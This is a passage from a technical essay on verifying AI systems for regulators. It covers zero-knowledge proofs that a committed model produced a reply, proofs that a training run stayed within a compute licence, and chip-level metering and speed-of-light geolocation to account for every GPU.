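C·r = (19×2 + 22×5, 43×2 + 50×5) = (148, 336)

The last two lines agree, so the verifier accepts. If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last line would have ended in 341 and the verifier would have rejected the claim.

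For 2 × 2 matrices, the check takes 12 multiplications, more than the 8 needed to compute the product itself. But for n × n matrices, the check takes 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes n³. When n = 4,096, the check takes about 50 million multiplications and the product takes about 69 billion, more than a thousand times as many.

A wrong C can still pass for some choices of r. Suppose one row of C is wrong, with errors d₁ and d₂. The row passes only if d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ = 0. If d₂ is not zero, then for any r₁ exactly one value of r₂ satisfies this equation, so a verifier who draws r₂ at random from a field of p numbers misses the error with probability 1/p. For larger matrices, the same argument shows that the probability is at most 1/p. With a prime of about 2.1 billion, one check misses a wrong C with probability at most 1 in 2.1 billion, and a second check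 with a fresh r squares that bound.

All this assumes that the prover did not know r in advance. A prover who expected r = (2, 5) could have changed the bottom row of C to (48, 48), because 48×2 + 48×5 is also 336. So the prover has to commit to its answer before it sees the random numbers. In most practical systems, the prover computes these numbers itself by hashing everything it has committed to so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transform, and anyone can later repeat the hash. A cheating prover could try many false answers until the hash produced numbers that let one pass, so designers want a far smaller chance of error than one in 2.1 billion. Solberg puts the error of the underlying interactive proof at 2^−103, under the usual idealised assumption about the hash function.

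Freivalds' check hides nothing, because the verifier reads all three matrices and one of them may contain the secret weights. Many provers for large models use a related method called sumcheck. Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, and in each round the prover and verifier use a random number to reduce a claim about a sum to a claim about a sum half as long. A sum of 2^n terms takes n rounds (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*), so a million terms take about 20. At the end, the verifier needs a single number that mixes all the weights at random. The prover supplies this number, along with evidence that it matches the commitment.

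Even that number reveals a little about the weights. Solberg's proofs disclose such numbers, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. As built, the system therefore suits models whose weights are already public. A zero-knowledge prover adds random masks to the commitments and messages, so the numbers the verifier sees carry no information about the weights.

### What a regulator could learn

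The most direct use is to enforce a rule that companies may serve only approved models. The regulator keeps a list of approved commitments, and a reply with a valid proof must have come from a model on that list. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* points out that the regulator would not need to see the weights or the hardware. A proof could also cover a safety filter, because a filter is a program too, and often a small neural network. The proof would show that the committed filter let the prompt through before the model answered, and the prompt could stay private as part of the witness.

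Proofs can also tie a published test score to particular weights. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, South and colleagues built a general tool for this that handles networks of up to 250,000 parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the idea to language models. The developer commits to a model, an auditor then chooses the inputs, and the developer proves how well the committed model does on them. The commitment comes first so that the developer can't train the model on those inputs. For a model of 13 billion parameters and a 512-token challenge, proving the operations that the system covers took 130.6 seconds.

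A valid proof shows that specific weights produced a specific answer. It doesn't show that the model is safe, because the same weights may give a dangerous answer to the next prompt. A proof can also confirm a model's score on a test, but the score tells us little if the test is poor.

A proof also can't show that no other model ran. A company could attach proofs to the replies it sends to auditors and serve everyone else from a different model. This is the problem of completeness again, and cryptography applied to one reply doesn't solve it. Even within a reply, a proof applies only to the tokens selected for checking, as Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Ticong adds that the customer has to get the model's commitment from a trusted party other than the service being checked. *NanoZK* (2026) explicitly requires the verifier to compare that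 commitment with the one used in the proof. Without this step, a company could commit to a cheaper model from the start and prove that it ran that one.

### Eight years of progress in about two

The first practical results concerned image recognition. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites zkCNN, which proved one run of a network with 15 million parameters in 88.3 seconds. In 2024, ZKML proved a run of an 81-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 in about an hour. The same year, zkLLM proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. VeriLoRA then extended proofs to fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. It covers LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Proving one step at 13 billion parameters took about 250 seconds, which according to Xia and colleagues is about a thousand times as long as the step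 itself.

In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) called such proofs impractical, repeating an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens. That estimate was too high because it assumed a separate proof for each new token, when a single pass over a finished reply can check all of its tokens. It also added 23 days for committing to the weights 2,000 times, but a company has to commit to them only once. Still, the conclusion was reasonable for the systems of the time, and *Beyond Training* (2026) reached a similar one this September. None of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs, and it rated the technique as still requiring research and development.

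The newest systems are much faster, as the developers' own figures show:

| System | What it proved | Parameters | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| VeriLoRA (2025) | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 250 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT (2025) | One pass of GPT-2 | 124 million | 21.8 seconds | 16-core processor |
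| Attestable (August 2026) | Inference | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | One H100 GPU |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | 223 seconds | One H100 GPU |
| Sable (November 2026) | One text of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |

To compare systems, Solberg divides proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token, FlashProve took 0.56 (counting only the parameters in use), and Sable took between 0.48 and 0.75 on the model in the table. Proving became roughly fifty times faster in two years, partly because of newer GPUs. zkLLM and FlashProve also hide the weights, which Sable does not.

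Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, according to the same article, and one commitment serves about 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's report as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

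FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than a normal conversation. Sable handles up to 16,384, but its proofs for the model in the table are 135 to 346 MiB. Long texts also take disproportionately long. Solberg took 1.57 times as long on one text of 16,384 tokens as on four texts of 4,096 tokens each, because the model relates every token to all earlier ones. Attestable's figure is harder to assess because the company labels its results as alpha, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, and has not published its code, according to Infobae.

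### Exact proofs of inexact arithmetic

GPUs normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after every step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the order of additions therefore affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on its software and on how many requests it is handling at once. Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which word a language model outputs, and every later word may then differ.

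These proof systems need a calculation with exactly one right answer, so their designers replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. The proof applies to that version, and the company's replies won't match it unless the company also serves that version. In a test reported by Ticong, none of 192 stored replies generated by ordinary floating-point software matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. FlashProve can optionally tolerate deviations, but a reply that passes under that policy could have been generated in some other way.

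Solberg measured how much quality is lost in the exact, whole-number version. For the model in the table, the exact version's top-ranked next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The exact version scored 1.4 percentage points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.6 points lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Companies already accept small losses when they compress models to save memory, though two common forms of compression lost less in the same tests. With 32 requests at once, the exact version also generated text at 79% of the speed of one of those compressed versions. These losses seem tolerable, but a regulator would have to make sure that the safety tests were run on the exact version, since it differs slightly from the model the developer trained.

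Other researchers want to prove the floating-point calculation itself. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to do this without changing how companies serve their models, by checking that each operation's result is within permitted rounding. Song is an independent researcher, and the main reported proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proof software with built-in floating-point operations. A mismatch between the proved calculation and the one the GPUs ran matters more in training, because the verifier wants to know what the GPUs did.

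The other common limit is that the verifier learns the model's architecture. The equations depend on how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how they connect, so anyone who knows the equations knows the architecture, even if the weights stay hidden. FlashProve has this limit, as did OpenMined's attestation trial with Anthropic. Infobae mentions that the time FlashProve takes to generate a proof might also reveal something about the weights. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) describes hiding the architecture as a possibility for the field, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would do this by including its description in the witness. Song leaves it for later work. The limit doesn't matter for open-weight models, whose architecture is already public, but a regulator would most want to check developers with secret designs.

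### The price next to attestation

Well-configured confidential computing slows inference by a few percent. FlashProve's proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same prompts with ordinary software. Solberg's proofs for the model in the table took 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number version, and about 90 times as long as running a fast compressed version in the one case compared. A proof for 4,096 tokens cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, which is affordable for a medical or legal answer that somebody may dispute but far too expensive for every chatbot message.

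Xia and colleagues explain why proving is slow. AI chips are fast because they have circuits for low-precision multiplication, which provers could hardly use until recently. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value as well as the weights. Proving one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model required 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the work fitted on one GPU only because the prover handled the layers one at a time.

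For the extra money, the person checking a proof no longer has to trust the chip maker or whoever guards the building. A stolen hardware key does not help anyone forge a proof, and a government that distrusts American chips can check the proof on its own machines. It still has to trust the verifier software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol's security properties, and wrote a slow reference verifier that agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

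Checking only part of a run is faster than proving all of it, but less certain. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the company running the model commits to all the values in a run and reveals only those along a few random paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. However, the verifier sees some of the actual weights, and checking only a few random paths can miss a small change.

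Full proofs on a random sample of replies may be the better compromise. If a company had to prove one reply in a thousand, FlashProve's overhead would fall to between 7% and 9%. If one reply in a hundred came from an unapproved model, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Sampling works only if the company doesn't know in advance which replies the regulator will pick, and the regulator picks from all of them. Somebody also has to keep the prompts until the regulator has chosen, but a service like Apple's promises to delete them immediately.

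## Proving that a training run stayed within its licence

A zero-knowledge proof about a model's replies doesn't show how much compute was used to train it. Two developers could reach identical test scores after using 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and their proofs would look the same. To enforce the licence rule, a verifier needs evidence about the training run itself, which may have ended months ago and used thousands of chips.

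### Snapshots and inspectors

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the design that later proposals build on. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a slice of the weights, and the slice changes with every training step. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work, copies the slice to the developer's storage and records its hash where the developer can't change it. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in innocuous weights just before each snapshot. The developer also keeps a transcript of the run, containing the data, the settings and some intermediate weights.

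Inspectors later pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce a training transcript that leads to matching weights. A slice of the weights contains millions or billions of numbers, and Shavit considers it plausible that nobody could invent a false transcript that leads to exactly those numbers. The genuine transcript then shows how much compute the run used.

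For large runs, the number of inspections is manageable. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100 chips and secretly uses about 10^25 FLOP on a run within one month. Even at full speed, this takes about 115,000 chip-days, or nearly 4% of what the company's chips can do in that time. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips involved will have taken at least one. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of holding evidence. With 63 inspections a month, the chance that none of them finds evidence is 0.964^63, or about 10%. Shavit estimates that the world would need about 232 inspectors to watch ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

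This calculation counts only snapshots taken after a run has crossed the threshold, because earlier ones are not evidence of a violation. The detection guarantee therefore applies only to runs that reach twice the threshold, so a regulator who wants to enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP has to set the threshold at 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

A harder problem is that the same chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and the firmware cannot reliably recognise training. Shavit concludes that some chips would have to stay exempt for now, so the guarantee would apply only to chips that a developer lets the verifier monitor.

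Checking the transcripts is also difficult. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would repeat random segments on computers that both sides have secured. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake results it never computed, and that inspectors would need further tests to catch this. The secured computers would also have to load the developer's data and weights, and a developer could reasonably refuse to put its most valuable files on a machine that a rival government helped to build.

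### The price of proving everything

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could show that a training run stayed within its licence without the data or weights ever leaving its hands. Shavit ruled out such proofs as too inefficient for large runs. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues later put the overhead at about 500,000 times the cost of training. At that rate, a proof for a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion.

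Training is harder to prove than inference partly because each step involves more computation. A step begins with a forward pass, which is the same calculation as inference. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the model's error, and a program called the optimiser adjusts the weights. The next step starts from the adjusted weights, so a false result affects every later step. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, adds that training often involves randomness, which the proof also has to account for.

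Early provers could handle only small models. *zkLLMPoT* reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving a million steps would take more than 28 years. *zkLLMPoT*'s own method tests only the finished model, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. This also means it can't enforce a licence, because the regulator wants to know the length of the training.

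### Recording the run as it happens

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the 500,000-fold overhead. The developer would keep a tamper-evident record of the whole run but prove only the parts that an auditor picks at random.

The hash that the developer publishes before training covers the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of the training procedure. The specification lists every operation in a training step, the order in which the GPUs add numbers, how the machines exchange data and the random seed that sets the order of the training examples. For a compute licence, the hash also covers a public maximum number of FLOP. The specification stays private, and the auditor learns only the number of layers and the model's rough size.

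During training, the GPUs build Merkle trees over six sets of intermediate values in every layer, and the developer publishes the roots. A model like Llama 3.1 405B, with 126 layers, would produce 756 roots per step. Each step's entry in the published record includes a hash of the previous entry, so the developer cannot later replace an entry without changing every entry after it. A recorder that the auditor trusts, placed on the network cables, hashes the traffic between machines as independent evidence that the run took place.

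The developer must always prove the first step. After the developer publishes its hash, the auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The developer trains on them for one step from the committed starting weights and proves that it followed the specification. This shows that the specification describes something the GPUs actually do.

The auditor chooses the later checks with a random seed. It commits to the seed before training, so that it can't choose the checks to suit itself. It reveals the seed only after signing the end of the record, when the developer can no longer change anything.

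To answer a check, the developer loads the stored weights for the chosen step and runs the step again. It then feeds the intermediate values into a public checking program. This program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that proves a program ran correctly on inputs the verifier can't see.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate the check with a two-layer network spread over two machines. The first machine multiplies its data by its weights, replaces negative results with zero and sends everything to the second. For one randomly chosen result, the checking program:

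- opens the relevant row of data and column of weights against the published Merkle roots;
- multiplies and adds them in the specified order;
- compares the answer with the committed result and replaces it with zero if it is negative;
- looks for the final number at the right position in the traffic that the recorder hashed.

The auditor receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes that all these comparisons succeeded, and sees none of the numbers.

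Freivalds' check would reject honest work here, because its two sides add the numbers in different orders and floating-point rounding makes the results differ. The program instead recomputes individual entries exactly as the GPU did, including the rounding. It checks only a sample of entries, because each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations by the team's estimate, and a single entry can involve more than 16,000 of these operations.

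### Counting up to the limit

The licence itself needs very little extra machinery. With every step, the checking program updates a running total:

F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step, with F(t) ≤ F_max

F_step is the number of operations in one step, and F_max is the maximum that the developer declared. If the next step would take the total above F_max, no valid proof exists for that step.

For an example, take a model with 405 billion parameters that processes 16 million tokens in each step. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass takes about twice as much work, which makes six operations altogether. One step then takes

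6 × (405 × 10^9) × (16 × 10^6) ≈ 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP

A licence for 4 × 10^25 FLOP allows about 1.03 million steps, enough to process 16.5 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb behind these figures leaves out some smaller calculations, such as comparing tokens with one another, so a real licence would have to state exactly which operations count.

Whether such a run could get a licence depends on the proposal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements, four of which limit training compute. One would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25, and the remaining two above 10^27. Only the last two would allow this run, and both would require licensing or monitoring from 10^25 FLOP.

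The counter takes F_step from the developer's specification. It doesn't measure what the chips do, so a developer who wanted to exceed the limit would try to do more work than it had specified. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider several ways of doing this:

- **A wider model than declared.** Larger weight matrices produce a Merkle tree of a different shape, so the first weight the auditor opens fails the check.
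- **A deeper model than declared.** The published chain of layers ends too early, and the values passed back during training don't match the specification.
- **More data than declared.** If the developer trains on α times as much data as it committed to, a randomly chosen training example is in the committed dataset only with probability 1/α. After Q checks, the chance of having caught the developer is 1 − α^−Q. Seven checks catch a doubling of the data with 99% probability, but catching 10% extra with the same confidence takes 49.
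- **More steps than declared.** The machines exchange data at every step, so the recorder counts more exchanges than the developer's record contains.

The team estimates that these checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, compared with $7 million to $14 million for 500 to 1,000 proofs of complete steps.

These checks seem to me the strongest part of the design, because a developer who wants meaningful extra compute has to make a large change, which is easy to find. But the count of steps relies entirely on the recorder, which can't record traffic between the GPUs inside one server. A developer couldn't hide a whole run there, because eight H100s working at full speed would need about 40 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. A second cluster with no recorder on its cables is a much bigger worry, and no proof about the declared run can rule it out.

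### What random checks miss

Sampling is less reliable when the cheating is small. If a fraction f of the entries in a matrix is wrong, one random check misses the problem with probability 1 − f, and k checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^k. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend 4,605 checks per matrix:

| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 checks all miss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99^4,605 ≈ 10^−20 |
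| 0.1% | 0.999^4,605 ≈ 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.9999^4,605 ≈ 63% |

Restoring the original confidence for errors in 0.1% of entries takes ten times as many checks, and so roughly ten times as much proving.

The same formula applies to the choice of steps. If 1% of the steps are false, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen steps include none of them is about 4 in 100,000. If only one step in the 1.03-million-step run is false, the chance of choosing it is about 0.1%.

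A few hidden steps hardly matter for a compute licence. Each step uses about a millionth of the allowance, so a developer who wanted to exceed the limit by 1% would have to hide about 10,000 of them. Hidden steps matter much more for a rule about content, such as a ban on training with instructions for making weapons, because a few steps might be enough to teach a model something forbidden. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that rules on data would need denser sampling.

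Storage also limits what the auditor can check. One copy of the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so keeping the latest 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre. Keeping all 1.03 million steps would take more than 800,000 terabytes. The developer can instead save occasional copies and recreate the steps between them, or the auditor can finish checking each stretch of the run before the developer deletes its records. In either case, the auditor has to treat a missing record as a failed check. If it picked another step instead, the developer could hide a violation by deleting the records that show it.

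### Which figures come from measurements

Nobody has yet used this design to prove a training run. The figures that support it range from actual tests to forecasts:

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1.6 to 8.2% slowdown from making training exactly repeatable | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| 0.5 to 1.5% slowdown from hashing | Estimate for optimised software; a simpler version adds 1.6 to 3.3% |
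| 2 to 10% total slowdown at 405 billion parameters | Estimate |
| Proofs costing 0.33% of a $100 million training budget | Estimate from an assumed proving speed |
| Working proof of concept within about 36 months | Forecast from June 2026 |

Training must be exactly repeatable because the developer has to reproduce the committed values bit for bit when it reruns a step. This requirement slowed training more as the texts got longer, by 1.6% at 2,048 tokens, 3.9% at 4,096 and 8.2% at 8,192. Most of the slowdown came from the backward pass through attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another.

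The test also divided the work more simply than many large runs do. Developers often split individual matrix multiplications among the GPUs in a server, which then add up their partial results. The settings that make this addition repeatable cut its communication speed by 64% or more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect this to slow a whole run only slightly, because the GPUs can calculate while they communicate, and they propose custom software to remove the slowdown. They have not measured the slowdown or tested the software on a full run.

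The proving costs are more speculative. The team estimates that proving one full step with a batch of 2,048 tokens would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. A step with 16 million tokens contains nearly 8,000 batches of that size, so the auditor would have to pay far more or sample the batches as well. The team also warns that its assumed proving speed may be optimistic.

The new design is cheaper largely because it leaves most of the run unproved, so comparing its 2 to 10% with the earlier 500,000-fold estimate can mislead. At $14,000 each, proofs for all 1.03 million steps would cost about $14 billion, or more than 140 times the training budget, even if each proof checked only a sample of the step's entries. A good sample may well be enough for a licence, but it doesn't give the same guarantee as a proof of the whole run.

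### What the design does not cover yet

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider backpropagation the riskiest because, by their account, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, even for a model with a million parameters. Provers that use whole numbers have worked with larger models. zkDL handled networks with tens of millions of parameters, and VeriLoRA proved training steps for a small add-on to a 13-billion-parameter model. The team argues that the checks used for the forward pass should also work for floating-point backpropagation, because both use the same basic operations. If they don't, the team says it would have to redesign the protocol.

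Matching the recorder's data to the developer's record is also difficult. The messages between GPUs often contain partial sums, and their layout depends on software settings that can change between versions. The auditor needs a fixed format to know which bytes correspond to which committed number. The team suggests modifying NVIDIA's communication software or persuading NVIDIA to support a verifiable mode.

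An honest developer could fail a check because chips occasionally make undetected arithmetic errors. The team expects between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. An auditor who rejected every mismatch would sometimes punish a developer for a faulty chip, but tolerating mismatches would let cheaters blame their hardware. To distinguish hardware errors from cheating, auditors would need statistics on how often and in what ways current chips fail, which nobody has yet collected.

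The design also covers only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few specialised parts, called experts. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion per token. Counting all the parameters would overstate its compute about thirtyfold, but counting only the declared number of active parameters would understate it if the developer secretly used more experts. The record therefore has to include the router's choices at every step.

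In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The training data consists of the model's own attempts, so the developer has to prove that the committed model produced them. If another model graded the attempts, the auditor needs a record of that model's training too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, which a fixed program can grade. The difficulty of verifying reinforcement learning could matter for enforcement because one proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on training after the initial phase.

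The design also does not cover runs that span several data centres. Different organisations may control the cables between sites, and the auditor would have to reconcile records from several recorders. A developer might split a run this way to avoid attention. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines an extreme case, in which an evader trains a model similar to Llama 3.1 405B on many small clusters linked by consumer internet connections.

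Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say these could be added without a new design. That may be right, but a regulator would probably want to license the kinds of runs that the design does not yet cover. If it covered only dense models trained in one data centre, developers could easily avoid it by training another kind of model or by spreading the run across several data centres.

### Progress since June 2026

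The most relevant advance is theoretical. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs in which both the prover and the verifier round their numbers. The proofs build on a version of sumcheck that tolerates small errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues had named this version as a promising replacement for the checks on individual entries, and estimated that such a replacement could make proofs 10 to 100 times more efficient.

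The method uses two tolerances. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose answer is within the smaller tolerance of the exact result, and almost always rejects an answer that is off by more than the larger one. The proof guarantees nothing about errors between the two. A cheating prover could try to use the allowance at every stage to shrink a large error until it passes. To prevent this, Das and colleagues work backwards from the final check to set the tolerances, so that a large error in the answer will, with high probability, still be too large when the verifier reaches the inputs.

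For a compute licence, an approximate proof could be good enough, since the regulator cares more about whether the work took place than about the last digit of the result. It might also remove the need for exactly repeatable training, which causes most of the measured slowdown. But Das and colleagues proved their theorems for general calculations, and these would still have to be applied to a training run. Their analysis also requires numerical precision that grows with the depth of the calculation, which could be a serious problem for GPUs that train with 16-bit numbers.

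*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) continues the work on the network recorder, proposing a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust. The verifier would still need something like the step proofs to establish which calculation produced the recorded traffic.

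## Accounting for every chip

A firm with 10,000 GPUs could correctly prove how 9,900 of them trained its licensed model and still use the other 100 for a secret run. An H100's top speed is roughly 10^15 FLOP a second, so 100 of them could together perform about 10^17 FLOP a second and reach 10^24 FLOP in about 116 days. GPUs rarely sustain their top speed in training, and at 40% of it the run would take about 290 days.

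A run of that size would break only the strictest of the proposed limits. But 1% of a fleet of 200,000 GPUs is 2,000 GPUs, which at top speed could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days.

No proof about the declared run can rule out a secret one. To show that every run was declared, the verifier has to know how many chips there are, where they are, and what each one was used for over time. Some designs build the record-keeping into the chip. Others leave the chip unmodified and record the data that goes in and out.

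### An allowance that runs down

A chip can be made to stop unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that scatters thousands of small licence blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of circuitry that the chip can't work without. It works like this:

1. The block generates a nonce, so that an operator can't use the same licence twice.
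2. The issuer signs a licence that contains the nonce and a usage allowance.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer fixed in permanent memory, and adds the allowance to its counter.
4. The counter runs down as the chip works. At zero, the block halts its piece of circuitry and the chip stops producing usable results.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks this budget looks tight once designers add protection against physical attacks.

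Suppose the firm has a licence for 10^25 FLOP and the issuer gives each of its 10,000 chips an allowance of 10^21. A chip running at top speed would use up its allowance in 11.6 days. The 100 secret GPUs would stop after a combined 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what they needed, and only the issuer could grant more.

An allowance gives less assurance when a firm also serves models to the public, because the firm needs a much larger one. The counter runs down at the same rate whatever the chip is doing, so the blocks limit the firm's total chip use but can't show whether 1% of it went into a secret training run.

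The issuer never sees the firm's data, code or weights, but it learns which chips need renewal and how often, and therefore how heavily the firm uses them. A licence that expires on a fixed date reveals only that the chip is still in service. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the technical volume of a three-part study, point out that date-based licences can arrive by any channel, so the chip needs no internet connection. They suggest bringing licences in through a data diode, a one-way link that lets no data out. If a licence lasts three months, an operator can ignore a new rule for three months, but very frequent renewals burden everyone.

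Part of this already exists commercially. Intel On Demand unlocks processor features by licence. Ansari reports a similar proposal from RAND, a research institute, in which a GPU would drop to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. Whoever signs the licences can also shut down the chips by refusing to renew them. Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable for one government alone to hold this power.

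### A separate processor as the meter

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) moves the meter out of the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne propose a small "guarantee processor", with a design that anyone can inspect, housed with the AI chip in a protective enclosure. They favour building it into the network card, because a GPU constantly exchanges data with other servers through that card during a large training run. The guarantee processor can then treat the GPU as a black box.

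The enclosure could show signs of tampering, which is enough if inspectors visit. A stronger version would permanently disable the chip if someone broke in. Makers of cryptographic processors have used such enclosures for decades, but AI chips give off far more heat. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four products on sale had the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic devices.

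Counting the operations behind a model is harder than counting those on one chip, because thousands of chips pass results back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single total, B would report 3,000, which includes A's 2,000. A would then add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

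FlexHEG avoids this by keeping a separate entry for every chip. Each guarantee processor attaches its whole log to the data it sends. The recipient copies any new entries and, where both logs have an entry for the same chip, keeps the higher figure. A's log then contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A log for a million chips is about 30 megabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep a similar running count inside a proof, but their count covers a run that the developer has declared, while FlexHEG's log covers every chip whose work could have influenced the result.

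Data from outside the cluster may contain the product of an earlier run that the log doesn't include. Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor to vouch for such data or a delay of several months before a cluster could use it. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP with a three-month delay, a developer who chained runs together would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

The method also assumes that each guarantee processor has an accurate count for its own GPU. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking the count from the GPU's performance counters, the code sent to the GPU or its power use, and checking it by recomputing a random part of the work. To recheck one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU, the guarantee processor would need roughly 1/192 of the GPU's computing power, which is a lot for a part meant to be small and simple. They roughly estimate that encrypting all the traffic on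 an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

The two new designs and the counters already in GPUs compare as follows, mostly on Ansari's assessment:

| Design | Where the count is kept | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's licence blocks | In thousands of blocks across the chip | No single part to defeat | Every block is exposed, with little room for defences |
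| FlexHEG | In one processor inside an enclosure | Easier to protect and to audit | Single point of failure, and nobody has measured the slowdown |
| Existing performance counters | In the GPU itself | The H100 already has them | Firmware can access them |

Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and a guarantee processor for international agreements. That division makes sense, but the guarantee processor is years away. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip maker would need one to four years to build it into leading designs, and that those chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in all. Until then, anyone with older chips could train without a meter. Replacing the network cards in existing servers would be faster, and Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. They mention an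 early prototype that measures power use. Ansari reports that, as of April 2026, nobody had manufactured the full design or tested it against physical attacks.

### Where the chips are

A meter doesn't help if someone has moved the chip out of the building. The usual proposal for locating a chip relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce, which the chip signs with its built-in key and returns. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the nonce, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Repeating this with several landmarks narrows down where the chip could be.

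An early reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided that the key is still inside it, because network delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. For the same reason, a late reply proves very little. The exchange reveals the chip's rough location to the landmarks, but nothing about its work.

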